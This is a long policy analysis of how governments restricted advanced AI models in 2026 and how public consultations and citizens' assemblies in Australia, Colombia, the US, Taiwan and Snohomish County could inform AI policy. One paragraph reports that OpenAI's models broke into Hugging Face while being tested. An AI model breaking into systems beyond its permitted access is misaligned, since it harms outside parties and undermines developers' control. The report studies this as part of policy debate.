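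Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, argued against slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing weaknesses in systems people use. But she thinks cryptography is strong largely because researchers have spent decades openly trying to break it, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but it is not obvious which position would benefit the company, since customers might buy more encryption out of either fear or confidence.

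A pause would help if China were most likely to learn of a weakness by stealing the companies' work, as some American officials feared, because there would be less to steal. If Chinese researchers would find the weakness anyway, a pause would only delay the warning to everyone who needs to change their systems. In a July comment quoted by Willison (2026), Matthew Green, another cryptographer, thought it was a good time for AI to get better at breaking codes. Organisations were already replacing older encryption with post-quantum systems, designed to withstand quantum computers, so it was better to find weaknesses before they finished.

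Better security around the findings would reduce the risk of theft while letting the research continue. The companies said they were improving security, which weakens the case for a complete pause but does not eliminate it, because even a well-guarded company can lose its secrets.

Secrecy also harms some organizations more than others. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, an order Trump signed in June gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems. A small hospital has to wait for its suppliers, and it does not know which weaknesses are most urgent. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. A patient's records may need to stay private for decades, so replacing the encryption in ten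 years will not protect a copy stolen today.

The NSA has interests of its own because it both makes and breaks codes. A small research team working closely with the agency would give it an early look at weaknesses it could use for spying. But on 2 December it publicly urged the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to new encryption, which counts against the suspicion that it wanted to keep the discoveries to itself. With two other agencies, it also said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". That reassured the public but made it harder to see why the companies should stop work.

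In November, Anthropic had shared sensitive results from separate research on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some post-quantum systems, with a group of outside cryptographers as well as the government before publishing them. In the joint statement on the secret weaknesses, the companies mentioned consulting only the government. A few trusted cryptographers could have questioned the case for a pause without revealing anything to an enemy, though they would not have represented hospitals or their patients.

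The table compares the three decisions.

| | Mythos Preview, April | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Cryptography research, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gained protection | Partners, and users of their software who installed the repairs | Possible victims of attacks, if the bypass was serious | Users of current encryption, if a pause prevented theft |
| Who bore the costs | Defenders without access; overloaded volunteer maintainers | Users everywhere, foreign staff, allied defenders and Anthropic | Researchers, and anyone who would have received an earlier warning |
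| Who had a say | Anthropic and US officials; by June also partners, the security industry and maintainers | US officials and Anthropic; reportedly Amazon | US officials and AI companies |
| Published estimate of the costs | None in Anthropic's announcements | No sign of one | No sign of one |

### What attacks cost, and whom they hurt

Leaving a dangerous model open to everyone can cost much more than restricting it. Anthropic put the worldwide cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, though it acknowledged that the cost is hard to estimate. Attacks on hospitals and schools can also expose private data and put lives at risk.

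Suppose the June withdrawal cost 100 million users ten cents a day each for 19 days, or $190 million in total. At $500 billion a year, cybercrime costs about $26 billion over the same period, so the withdrawal would have been worthwhile if it prevented slightly more than 0.7% of that. The ten-cent figure is invented, and the calculation leaves out small chances of a disaster, but it shows that a modest reduction in crime could justify a lot of inconvenience.

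That modest reduction is still far from certain. Keeping Fable 5 offline might have prevented serious attacks if Sacks was right about the bypass. But if Anthropic was right that other public models could do the same things, criminals could have used those instead, and the withdrawal would have prevented almost nothing. The benefit therefore depended mostly on how much Fable 5 added to what attackers could already do, and the government published no estimate of this.

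The total also doesn't distinguish small losses from severe ones. Most users could tolerate three weeks with an older model, whereas a successful attack can stop a hospital from treating patients, which is a good reason to give the possible victims' losses more weight. But some hospitals may need the restricted model to find flaws before an attacker does. One bank in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone had broken into a customer's email account, but customers of banks outside the programme did not have that help.

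In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that they named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. Some signatories sell the tools they expect defenders to need, so they benefit when customers are worried. The companies were also predicting who would be attacked, and a prediction is weaker evidence than a count of actual victims by size, sector and country.

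OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July while OpenAI was testing them. The company later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Limiting which customers could use the models would not have helped, because the attack happened during testing, so OpenAI needed stricter controls on its own work.

Restricting which customers can use a model mostly delays wider access to its capabilities. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. The delay is valuable if vulnerable organisations can use it to prepare, but industries such as water and health care had few places in the first Glasswing group. Organisations in these industries may need technicians to install fixes more than access to the model. A government that restricts a model to protect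 a small hospital could pay for that work and let the hospital's security staff keep using the model while everyone else waits.

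## Open consultations on AI policy and who answered them

The Commerce Department did not have to ask anyone outside government for comments before it forced Fable 5 offline in June 2026. The cheapest way to ask is an open call, in which a government publishes a document or a list of questions and lets anyone reply in writing by a deadline. This costs little beyond the time officials spend reading the answers. Several governments have used open calls for less urgent AI policy.

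### Three governments ask about AI

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared consultations in Australia, Colombia and the United States. Aaronson and Moreno chose countries they had not compared before, each in a different region and each with published comments. Some governments, such as Canada's, keep comments private, so these three may be more open than most.

Australia's industry department asked the public in June 2023 how the government should support responsible AI. Colombia's science ministry invited comments in January 2024 on a draft roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI. The following month, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, invited comments on AI models whose weights anyone can download.

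The Australian department made the most effort to reach people. It allowed about nine weeks for replies and held a virtual town hall for 345 people, along with 11 smaller roundtables. During the same period, an official inquiry reported on "Robodebt", an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients, and this may also have made Australians keener to comment.

The NTIA gave the public five weeks to comment. An official announced the call in speeches at Washington think tanks, and the agency published it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, which few people read unless their work requires it. The agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few.

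Colombia's ministry gave respondents nine days to comment on its draft roadmap. It announced the call on its website and social media but did not attach the draft, and one respondent complained that the draft was hard to find. One of the ministry's social media posts went out only five days before the deadline.

| Respondents | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 161 (36%) | 241 (74%) | 1 (1%) |
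| Companies and trade associations | 136 (30%) | 39 (12%) | 18 (25%) |
| Universities and research groups | 66 (15%) | 25 (8%) | 42 (58%) |
| Charities and civil society | 65 (15%) | 17 (5%) | 3 (4%) |
| Government bodies | 5 (1%) | 0 | 8 (11%) |
| Other | 14 (3%) | 4 (1%) | 1 (1%) |
| **Total** | **447** | **326** | **73** |

Australia received 510 submissions, of which 63 were confidential. The Colombian column is not quite comparable with the others because the ministry asked people which sector they worked in. The ministry also put unions in the same category as private companies, so the totals don't show whether any workers' representatives replied.

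Respondents to these consultations chose themselves, which is a bigger problem than how few took part. Aaronson and Moreno stress that fewer than 1% of each country's people participated, but that is a poor test of representativeness, since a good opinion poll needs only about a thousand people. In the United States, a large share of respondents were individuals, but that doesn't mean the NTIA heard from a cross-section of the public. A third of these individuals were anonymous, and the anonymous ones strongly favoured open models, which suggests that many already cared about the subject.

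### Who can afford to answer

Anyone may answer an open call, but they first have to hear about it, understand the document and find time to write. As Olson's argument about large groups predicts, this favours companies, whose policy staff can reply as part of their job, over people such as a nurse who uses an AI model at work and would have to reply in the evening. The form of the questions also matters. The Dutch lockdown website, where people chose among options, drew far more volunteers than the Australian, American and Colombian consultations combined.

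Companies and trade bodies are especially prominent among respondents when the subject is specialised. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, gave people six weeks in summer 2026 to comment on how financial firms should adopt AI. FSB (2026) lists responses from the American Bankers Association, Spanish and German banking associations, an insurers' association and at least one person writing independently, among others.

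Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied a much larger set of comments, from 40 American consultations related to AI. They excluded 10,452 of the 13,698 comments for being under two pages long, because earlier research suggested that such comments rarely contain much substance. Individuals had written at least 8,327 of the excluded comments. Further exclusions left 2,664 comments, of which businesses had written 709, more than any other group.

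The exclusion makes sense for a study of evidence, but officials who sorted comments the same way would lose most of what individuals sent them. Tran and colleagues also removed near-identical letters. In one such pair, an animation artist and a small business owner both wrote that AI companies were threatening their livelihoods. The second letter adds no argument, but officials can learn from it that another kind of worker expects to be harmed.

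In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, and civil society groups 2.3 times as many. This is some evidence against the fear that companies use public comments to overwhelm regulators with technical material. But a company can describe its own unpublished data without citing anything, and can also make its case in private meetings. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, describe research on a different tactic, in which organised interests submit enormous comments, apparently to prepare for a later lawsuit.

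The Trump administration's consultation on its AI Action Plan, which closed on 15 March 2025, drew more than 10,000 comments. According to Just Security, Google, OpenAI and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, wanted federal rules to override state AI laws. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, asked for independent oversight of AI in national security, and the News/Media Alliance wanted AI companies to negotiate licences with publishers. All five organisations had professional staff to write their comments.

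Scattered individuals sometimes answer consultations in large numbers. When the British government consulted on AI and copyright, 88% of respondents wanted AI companies to need a licence in every case. Only 3% backed the government's preferred option, and *Dream machine* (2026) reports that this support was concentrated among AI developers and large technology companies. Writers and musicians had a lot to lose, and many belonged to organisations that could alert them. The response is strong evidence that the proposal would meet fierce opposition from the people whose work it affected. But *Dream machine* goes too far in calling the 88% a vote "in the most literal sense", because nobody knows what the people who did not respond wanted.

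### Separate meetings for model developers

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how developers can comply with part of the AI Act. Independent experts wrote it through a process that combined an open call with something closer to negotiation. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and other groups joined in September 2024 and commented on successive drafts before the Commission published the final version in July 2025.

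Companies that build the models also had separate workshops with the experts in charge of the code. In 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave large technology companies privileged access. The Commission justified the workshops by saying that the code was mainly addressed to these companies.

It is fair to ask developers what is technically possible, because they know how long a safety test takes and a badly written rule could be impossible to follow. But people whom a model might harm also have a direct interest in how strict the tests are, and submitting a written comment does not let them respond to what a company says in a workshop. The experts could have held equivalent workshops for those people, or published each company's requests in time for others to reply.

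### How to tell whether comments changed anything

Aaronson and Moreno found little sign that comments had changed policy. A senior NTIA official said the agency had "listened to concerns", but the agency's report did not explain how comments had influenced it. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed. The ministry told the researchers that it had analysed the comments carefully and used relevant ones, but the final version kept the draft's structure and content and did not identify any changes.

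Australia did better. Its interim response, published five months after the deadline, summarised the comments and linked people's concerns to planned measures, including a temporary expert group on AI safeguards that worked until September 2024. The response cited comments from the software company Salesforce, an insurers' association and an anonymous individual. Aaronson and Moreno nevertheless judged that none of the three governments had been truly responsive. That seems harsh on Australia. A missing explanation is also weak evidence that comments had no effect, because officials may have changed their minds without recording why.

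A better test is to compare the draft with the final text. Researchers would list every change and every request in the submissions, record which group made each request, and match the changes to the requests. They would also need to count the requests that officials refused. Suppose companies make 100 requests and get 20, while unions make 10 and get 4. The companies get five times as many changes, although the unions succeed twice as often. To judge which group had more influence, researchers would have to assess how much each change mattered.

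*Chapter 3 Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns aimed at American agencies, takes a similar approach. It groups commenters into coalitions and codes whether each coalition got what it wanted in a random sample of rules. The study's *Chapter 5 Conclusion* suggests that campaigns work mostly by attracting members of Congress, whose involvement is associated with a better chance of winning. Comparing texts alone would not detect this influence through Congress.

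A match between a request and a policy can also be a coincidence. The Action Plan, published in July 2025, advised agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding federal money, which gave companies part of what they had asked for. But the administration already disliked AI regulation and might have written the same thing without any comments. The evidence of influence is most convincing when only one group made a request, officials had not considered it before, and they gave that group's reasons when they adopted it. Even these criteria miss companies that persuaded officials before the first draft and commenters who persuaded them not to change a draft.

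Studies of American regulations suggest that comments have some effect, mostly on details. Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised about economically important rules. Agencies made changes more than half the time when commenters wanted clearer wording, but much less often when they wanted substantive changes. Tran and colleagues cite research on 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mentioned comments from well-resourced groups while rejecting them, perhaps to protect the rule in court.

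### How many governments reply

Published responses to consultations make influence easier to trace, but few international comparisons count them. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined 24 countries and placed nearly 40% of them in its top two tiers for public participation and related measures. Countries in those tiers had consulted the public on AI since 2024 and had either published a response or set up a channel for complaints about AI. Some may have qualified with a complaints channel and no published response, so at most about 40% consulted the public and then published a response. Thirteen of the 24 are high-income countries, and the share could well be lower elsewhere. The report may also have missed some responses because it relied on public documents.

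*Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams et al., 2026) covers 135 countries but collects less information about each consultation. A law or policy can earn up to 16 points, including one for consulting stakeholders while writing it. A government gets that point whether it heard from 70 people or 70,000. It gets nothing extra for replying to them, so a government that wants a higher score has a small incentive to consult but no incentive to reply.

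Responding to consultation submissions need not take long. In March 2025, a group of experts advising California published a draft report on frontier models. The group received more than 60 submissions, at least a quarter each from academia, business and civil society, and finished the report about three months later. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) summarises the criticisms and explains how the experts used them.

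### Acting first and asking afterwards

In an emergency, a government could adopt a measure at once and open it to comments the same day. American agencies already do something similar when they have "good cause", such as an emergency. They can issue an interim final rule, which takes effect without a published proposal, and then invite comments on it.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported in 2012 that agencies had skipped the proposal stage for about 35% of major rules published between 2003 and 2010. Agencies often asked for comments on these rules afterwards but did not always respond, and when they did, they often improved the rules. This suggests that late comments can still be useful. It does not prove that requiring agencies to reply would improve every rule, because they may be more willing to respond when they already want to change something.

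In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted an interim final rule limiting exports of advanced chips and model weights. It allowed 120 days for comments, and most companies did not have to comply until that period ended. Google argued in its Action Plan submission that such rules should not place "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies. In May, two days before compliance was due, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The change of president explains that decision much better than the comments do. Still, the delay let companies object before they had to spend much on following the rule, a protection that people do not have when they lose access to a model on a Friday evening.

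Comments requested after a decision are a poor substitute for earlier ones when there is time for both, even if officials read them. By then, officials have defended the measure in public and may not want to admit a mistake. They have also made the first decision without facts that commenters could have supplied. Thevenard (2026) argues in *When Law Speaks Loudest* that bypassing comments can weaken the evidence behind a regulation.

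A useful emergency consultation would need a short deadline, perhaps a week, and only a few questions. It could ask what people have lost, who else is affected and what change would reduce the harm without increasing the danger. Colombia's nine-day consultation drew few people beyond academics and other professionals, so officials would also have to contact those least likely to see an announcement. In case an AI model is restricted, they could list small hospitals, open-source maintainers, unions and disability groups in advance and phone some on the first day.

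*DOCKET* (2026), a test of AI-written comments on American regulations, gives officials in a hurry a good reason not to ask an AI model what these groups would say. Real unions wrote mainly about safety. When researchers asked models to write as a union, most produced far more claims than real commenters did, but the claims were still mainly about procedure and economics. The instruction brought comments from OpenAI's GPT models at most a few percentage points closer to what unions had said, and comments from Meta's Llama models 10 to 18 points closer.

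The government would also need a duty to reply. American law already imposes one for ordinary regulations. Levin (2025) explains that about a decade ago the Supreme Court treated this duty as a procedural requirement, under which an agency "must consider and respond" to significant comments. It does not cover general requests for ideas, such as the one for the Action Plan, or the export-control letter that took Fable 5 offline. An emergency version could require officials to publish, within two or three weeks, the main losses people reported, the changes they made and why they rejected others. Officials would have a strong reason to meet the deadline if missing it caused the restriction to lapse.

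Had such a rule existed in June 2026, the Commerce Department could have opened a call the day after its letter and closed it on 20 June. That would have left six days to read the answers before it chose which organisations could use Mythos 5 again. A small hospital that relied on the model to check its software could have asked to be on that list without knowing anything about the flaw that worried the government.

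## Citizens' assemblies on AI, held and proposed

Unlike an open call for comments, a citizens' assembly starts with random invitations. Organisers usually pay participants and teach them about the subject before asking for their views. Taiwan's government held an assembly on AI and online deception in 2024, and Snohomish County, in the US state of Washington, held one on the county's own use of AI in 2026. Neither was part of an emergency response. In September 2026, two well-known supporters of assemblies proposed a global one on the pace of frontier AI. Campaigners also want assemblies to inform United Nations talks.

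### How an assembly works

Organisers start with a question, often called the remit, and an authority that has agreed to respond to the assembly's recommendations. Members question experts and then discuss the issue in small groups, where a facilitator tries to make sure everyone gets to speak. Finally, members vote on the recommendations they have drafted.

The lottery has to correct for the fact that some people are much more likely than others to accept an invitation. Suppose organisers write to 10,000 people, half of whom have a degree. If 6% of the graduates and 2% of the others accept, the pool of volunteers will contain 300 graduates and 100 non-graduates.

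| Invented example | Graduates | Non-graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Letters sent | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Volunteers | 300 | 100 |
| Average seats in a simple draw of 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Seats in a stratified draw of 40 | 20 | 20 |
| A volunteer's chance of a seat in the stratified draw | 7% | 20% |

In a stratified draw, organisers fill 20 seats from each group, so a volunteer without a degree is three times as likely to get a seat as a graduate volunteer. This exactly offsets graduates' greater willingness to accept the invitation, so before anyone opens a letter, people in both groups have on average the same 0.4% chance of becoming a member.

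Organisers can correct only for characteristics they ask about. Suppose half of the non-graduates distrust the government, and 1% of them accept the invitation, compared with 3% of the rest. Only 25 of the 100 non-graduate volunteers will then be distrustful, so the 20 chosen will include about five of them instead of ten. The French vaccination panel reduced this problem by balancing its members by their attitude to vaccines, but organisers have to know in advance which attitudes matter. Payment and childcare also help, by allowing more people to accept.

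### An afternoon online in Taiwan

By 2024 criminals were using deepfakes (realistic fake videos, images or voices) in online advertisements to cheat people. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's minister of digital affairs, wanted to respond without the government censoring the internet. In a talk published on archive.tw, Tang recalled that the ministry sent 200,000 text messages to random phone numbers, asking what Taiwan should do. The texts came from 111, a number people know belongs to the government, so recipients were less likely to mistake them for a scam.

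Thousands of people volunteered. Tang said the ministry chose 447 of them by stratified lottery to match the population by gender, education, occupation and place of residence. They met online on 23 March 2024 in an event that the ministry ran with academic partners, according to *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Tang described sending the texts in March as the launch of the assembly, so recruitment probably took at most about three weeks. Preparing the questions and background videos would have taken extra time.

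The discussion lasted one afternoon. Members met in groups of about ten, with software instead of a human facilitator. Tang said that people had to convince the other nine at their table before an idea could go further. The organisers used deliberative polling, in which participants answer the same survey before and after the discussion so that researchers can see whether their opinions changed. Of the 447 participants, 436 stayed to the end and completed both surveys.

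Digital practitioners made up a larger share of the assembly than of the population, so it was not quite the miniature Taiwan that Tang described. According to Participedia, an online database of public participation, 12 of the assembly's 44 groups consisted of digital practitioners and 32 of other citizens. If all the groups were the same size, about 120 of the 447 members worked in the digital sector, more than a quarter. They sat separately, so they could not dominate the other tables, but combined results for all members would give their opinions far more weight than they have in the population.

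Taiwan's Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act came into force on 31 July 2024, 130 days after the assembly. It requires online advertising platforms to verify their advertisers' identities, have a plan for dealing with fraud and promptly remove fraudulent content when told to (Taipei Times, 2025). By July 2025 it covered seven platforms, including Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. In May 2025 officials announced a fine of NT$1 million (about US$33,000) for Meta, Facebook's owner, because it had not disclosed who was behind some advertisements (Taipei Times). Less than six weeks later they fined Meta another NT$15 million over 23 more cases, according to TRT World's *Taiwan fines Meta with over $512,000 for lacking advertiser transparency* (2025).

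The government had other reasons to pass the law, so the timing alone doesn't show that the assembly led to it. Telecom and online fraud made up between 18% and 31% of new cases at district prosecutors' offices, according to Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*. The law is also much broader than the assembly's discussion. *Taiwan*, a briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie, lists banks, phone companies, online shops, game companies and businesses dealing in virtual assets among those with new duties. The members spent their afternoon on false information as well as fraud, and the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* describes an exchange of views about balancing self-regulation with government oversight rather than a demand for a particular rule.

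The assembly most likely affected the part of the law on advertising platforms, by giving officials some evidence that the public would not see new duties for Facebook as censorship. Comparing drafts from before and after 23 March would be a good way to check this. The minister who had called the assembly also ran the department that would enforce the rules, so the assembly's advice could easily reach that department.

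### Three weekends in Snohomish County

The council of Snohomish County, north of Seattle, voted 3–1 in July 2025 to hold a citizens' assembly (often called a civic assembly in the United States) on the county's use of AI, according to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026). The county has more than 870,000 residents and is the largest place in the United States to have held a citizens' assembly. In August 2025, reporters drew more attention to the subject by showing that officials in two Washington cities had used chatbots for speeches, policy documents and replies to residents.

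Civic Genius, the non-profit that ran the assembly with money from five foundations, posted 15,000 invitations. It took the addresses from voter and tax records, which leave out many people without stable housing, so it also delivered about 250 invitations by hand to social service organisations and care providers. It then used a computer program to select a representative group of 40, as the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* explains.

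Fewer than 40 people made the recommendations. Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that 32 residents came on the first day and 29 took part in the final stage, although several accounts, including the announcement of New America's online event *Assembling in the Age of AI*, say that 40 deliberated. The organisers had balanced the full group of 40, and the 11 who were missing by the end may have differed from the others, for instance by being more likely to work at weekends.

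Members received $500 for about 40 hours, or $12.50 an hour, and the organisers provided childcare. The members included a teacher, a social worker, a retired engineer and a police officer in training (KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026)). One was a software engineer who used AI every day, and another described herself as "very against AI".

On the first weekend, in early May 2026, members heard from academics, technology executives and a former prime minister of Norway. They also read a list of the AI tools the county already used, including number-plate cameras and software that suggests questions for emergency call handlers to ask. Some were surprised by how many there were. On the second weekend, they acted out scenes, including one in which a caller having a heart attack tries to get help from an automated operator that keeps misunderstanding, and began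 writing recommendations. Groups pinned their drafts to the walls for other members to comment on. One draft would have made the county stop using any system with an error rate above 15%, but some members wanted a limit nearer 5%.

No county staff addressed the assembly, so members did not hear from the employees who would have to use AI. Nate Nehring, a councilmember who had sponsored the project, had recommended sending people from the IT department, but the county executive kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence. The executive's worry was reasonable, because officials who have already bought a tool have a reason to defend it. But some of the speakers had commercial interests too, since they might sell AI to the county. One worked for Dell, and another ran Civic Marketplace, a company involved in public procurement.

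On the third weekend the members voted anonymously on their phones. A recommendation needed at least 80% support, and 35 of more than 50 passed. The members wanted people to make all final decisions, and wanted staff to say when they had used AI to answer an email. If an algorithm's decision harmed a resident, an employee would have to check the decision and offer an appeal. A new oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees would classify systems by risk and plan how to audit them. The sole unanimous recommendation was that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution to a problem.

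The recommendation that did most to protect workers narrowly failed. It would have let the county use AI as a tool for employees but not to replace a whole department or type of job. It got 79% of the 29 votes, which works out to 23, one short of the 24 it needed. The votes of a few people who had dropped out could have changed the result. The organisers still listed it in the report, in a group of recommendations that had won more than half of the votes.

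Under an 80% threshold, any six of the 29 members can block a proposal. This stops a narrow majority from overriding a sizeable minority, but it also lets six members block a proposal that would protect other people. If county clerks have more to lose from automation than other residents do, requiring 80% while weighting all votes equally can leave them worse off than a simple majority would.

### What the county did next

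The members presented their report to the council on 8 July 2026. The council had agreed beforehand to receive and respond to the recommendations, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. HeraldNet reported in January that the council would say which proposals it did or did not plan to carry out, and why, and that there would be public hearings before anything became law.

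Little seems to have happened since then. The council recognized the assembly, according to *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026), but by early December there was no sign that it had passed any of the 35 recommendations or published a reply to each of them. Five months is not long for a local government that has to hold hearings, so the council may still act. According to *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (Sanford, 2026), Councilmember Jared Mead had warned that the council probably could not adopt everything, but said he would consider it "a disappointment" if members simply filed the report away.

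The council moved much faster on data centres, which house the computers that run AI models. Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*, reported on 25 June that the council had halted their development for at least six months while it worked out permanent rules. Some assembly members had wanted to discuss data centres in May and June. Jessica Rhodes, a behavioural specialist at a primary school, complained that facilitators kept steering them back to the county's own use of AI. She and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the organisers eventually agreed to print them as an appendix.

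It is unclear whether the appendix influenced the moratorium. The council could have consulted 29 residents who had just spent about 40 hours studying AI, some of whom had already written proposals on the subject of its emergency measure. Six months would have been long enough to call them back, since the original process had taken about four months from posting the invitations to the final vote.

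### The case for a global assembly

Local officials can decide how their staff use chatbots, but not how quickly companies build more powerful models. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposed a citizens' assembly to consider that pace. Hélène Landemore is a political scientist at Yale, and Tang is now Taiwan's cyber ambassador. Their essay appeared on 23 September, eleven days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for models to improve more slowly. The heads of OpenAI and xAI quickly agreed with him, and more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support an international slowdown.

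Landemore and Tang argue that agreement among chief executives will not stop the race. Each company fears that its rivals will carry on, and the American and Chinese governments have the same fear about each other. US companies and officials cite competition with China as their main argument against binding rules, so the international race helps keep the domestic one going.

They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a problem from game theory that goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller meal but a certain one. Nobody prefers the hare, and a hunter goes after it only if he doubts that the others will stay. With two companies and some invented payoffs, the choice facing one of them looks like this:

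| Payoff to company A | Company B slows down | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 4 | 0 |
| **A races** | 3 | 3 |

If A thinks there is a probability *p* that B will slow down, then slowing down is worth 4*p* to A on average, while racing is always worth 3. A should therefore slow down if *p* is above 75%. Neither company needs the threat of punishment, because each does best by slowing down as long as it is confident enough that the other will too. Trust becomes harder as the number of companies grows. If A has five rivals who decide independently, and the slowdown fails if any one of them defects, A needs to be about 94% sure of each.

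But the argument depends heavily on the 3 in the bottom left-hand corner, which is company A's payoff from racing alone. If that payoff were 5, A would do better by racing, whatever B did. That is a prisoner's dilemma, in which reassurance is not enough and somebody has to penalise those who race. Landemore and Tang put a low value on a lead in AI because they think it would be temporary and could ruin everyone, including the leader. A government that thinks a lead would be permanent, or that the danger is small, would value it much more. Governments that agree with Landemore and Tang and governments that don't might both say that they cannot slow down because of China, so we can't tell from public statements whether a government thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma.

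If it is a stag hunt, the companies and governments need a way to check on one another. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman have promised to give independent evaluators about as much access to their systems as employees have. Landemore and Tang consider this a good start on verification, but point out that the laboratories would hire the evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves. A rival company would have little reason to believe the results, and a rival government even less. They therefore want an assembly to serve as a witness that all sides find credible. It would represent humanity's diversity, be independent of both the laboratories and national governments, and have a mandate covering the pace of frontier AI.

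Choosing members by lottery prevents companies from cultivating them before they are selected, and most people in the world have no financial interest in which laboratory wins. But randomly chosen members could not tell for themselves whether a company had secretly trained a larger model. They would have to rely on technical inspectors, whom rivals would also need to trust. An assembly seems better suited to deciding how much risk is acceptable, or to choosing the inspectors, than to certifying that a company has kept its word.

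Independence from governments would also be difficult to guarantee. If seats followed population, an assembly of 1,000 would have about 170 members from China and 40 from the United States. American officials would probably suspect that the Chinese government could pressure its citizens, and Chinese officials might say the same about Americans or their allies. The two governments might find equal numbers from each country more acceptable, but this would make the assembly less representative of everyone else.

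### Local assemblies and the United Nations

Landemore has supported a global assembly for years. In an article with Tang and Andrew Sorota, Landemore (2023) argued that new government agencies for AI might help but that the world also needed more ambitious and democratic solutions. In 2024 Landemore backed a plan to launch a permanent global assembly at a UN summit that September.

The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for public participation in international AI policy, wants to start with assemblies that communities hold themselves. It would connect these, along with global deliberation, to the places where governments negotiate. Connected by Data, a British non-profit, is its interim secretariat, and its supporters are mostly charities, universities and campaign groups. By 11 July 2026 it had launched a white paper, and on 31 July it published recommendations for the next UN Global Dialogue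 on AI Governance. In September it was holding workshops to design a toolkit for communities.

According to the summary of the campaign's white paper, the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, decisions about AI will lack legitimacy and risk a public backlash unless the people they affect help shape them. Before the campaign, Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) considered several ways to involve the public. In one, partners around the world would hold local discussions in a common format, and somebody would combine the findings in a global report. In another, a group of experts would pay for discussions of AI in existing assemblies, such as a standing assembly on climate change.

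Many local meetings would be cheaper than flying participants to one place, and people could speak their own languages. But whoever writes the global report would have a lot of influence over what diplomats hear. A village in India and a suburb of Paris may want incompatible things, and a summary written to find common ground could omit the disagreement. Publishing each assembly's own conclusions beside the summary would help. Because the UN Dialogue is a place for discussion, the campaign is better suited to influencing long-term rules than decisions that governments have to make in days.

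### Convening an assembly in time

Nearly a year passed between the Snohomish council's vote to hold an assembly and the presentation of the final report. Taiwan sent invitations and held discussions in a few weeks, but even that would have been too slow for the June 2026 withdrawal of Fable 5, which lasted less than three weeks. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* recommends meetings in as many countries as possible, ending in a global assembly, if the world has a few years to reduce the risks, but adds that "we may not have that much time".

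A government could save time by recruiting a standing panel before an emergency. Members would learn the basics about AI in advance, agree to be on call and meet online within a day or two. People who can attend at short notice are unusual, though, so the panel would have to be large. For example, a panel of 1,000 might have 500 members who can easily leave their jobs and 500 who can't. If 40% of the first group and 10% of the second could attend on a day's notice, 200 and 50 people would be available. A simple draw of 40 from these 250 would produce about 32 people from the first group and eight from the second, so the organisers would need to stratify again and take 20 from each.

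Governments have tried standing citizens' panels, but none seems to have called one in to advise on an AI emergency within days. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, includes the example of the Paris Citizens' Assembly, which has been permanent since 2021 and regularly replaces its members. Rotation matters because people who serve for years come to know the officials and may stop thinking like the public. Baden-Württemberg's COVID-19 forum was also a long-term body, but it was not for urgent decisions.

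An assembly could also do its work before and after an emergency. The blog post *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are good at saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept, but badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes specialised knowledge and has to happen quickly. It therefore suggests that an assembly set the limits of emergency action in advance, leave officials to act within them, and later judge whether they did.

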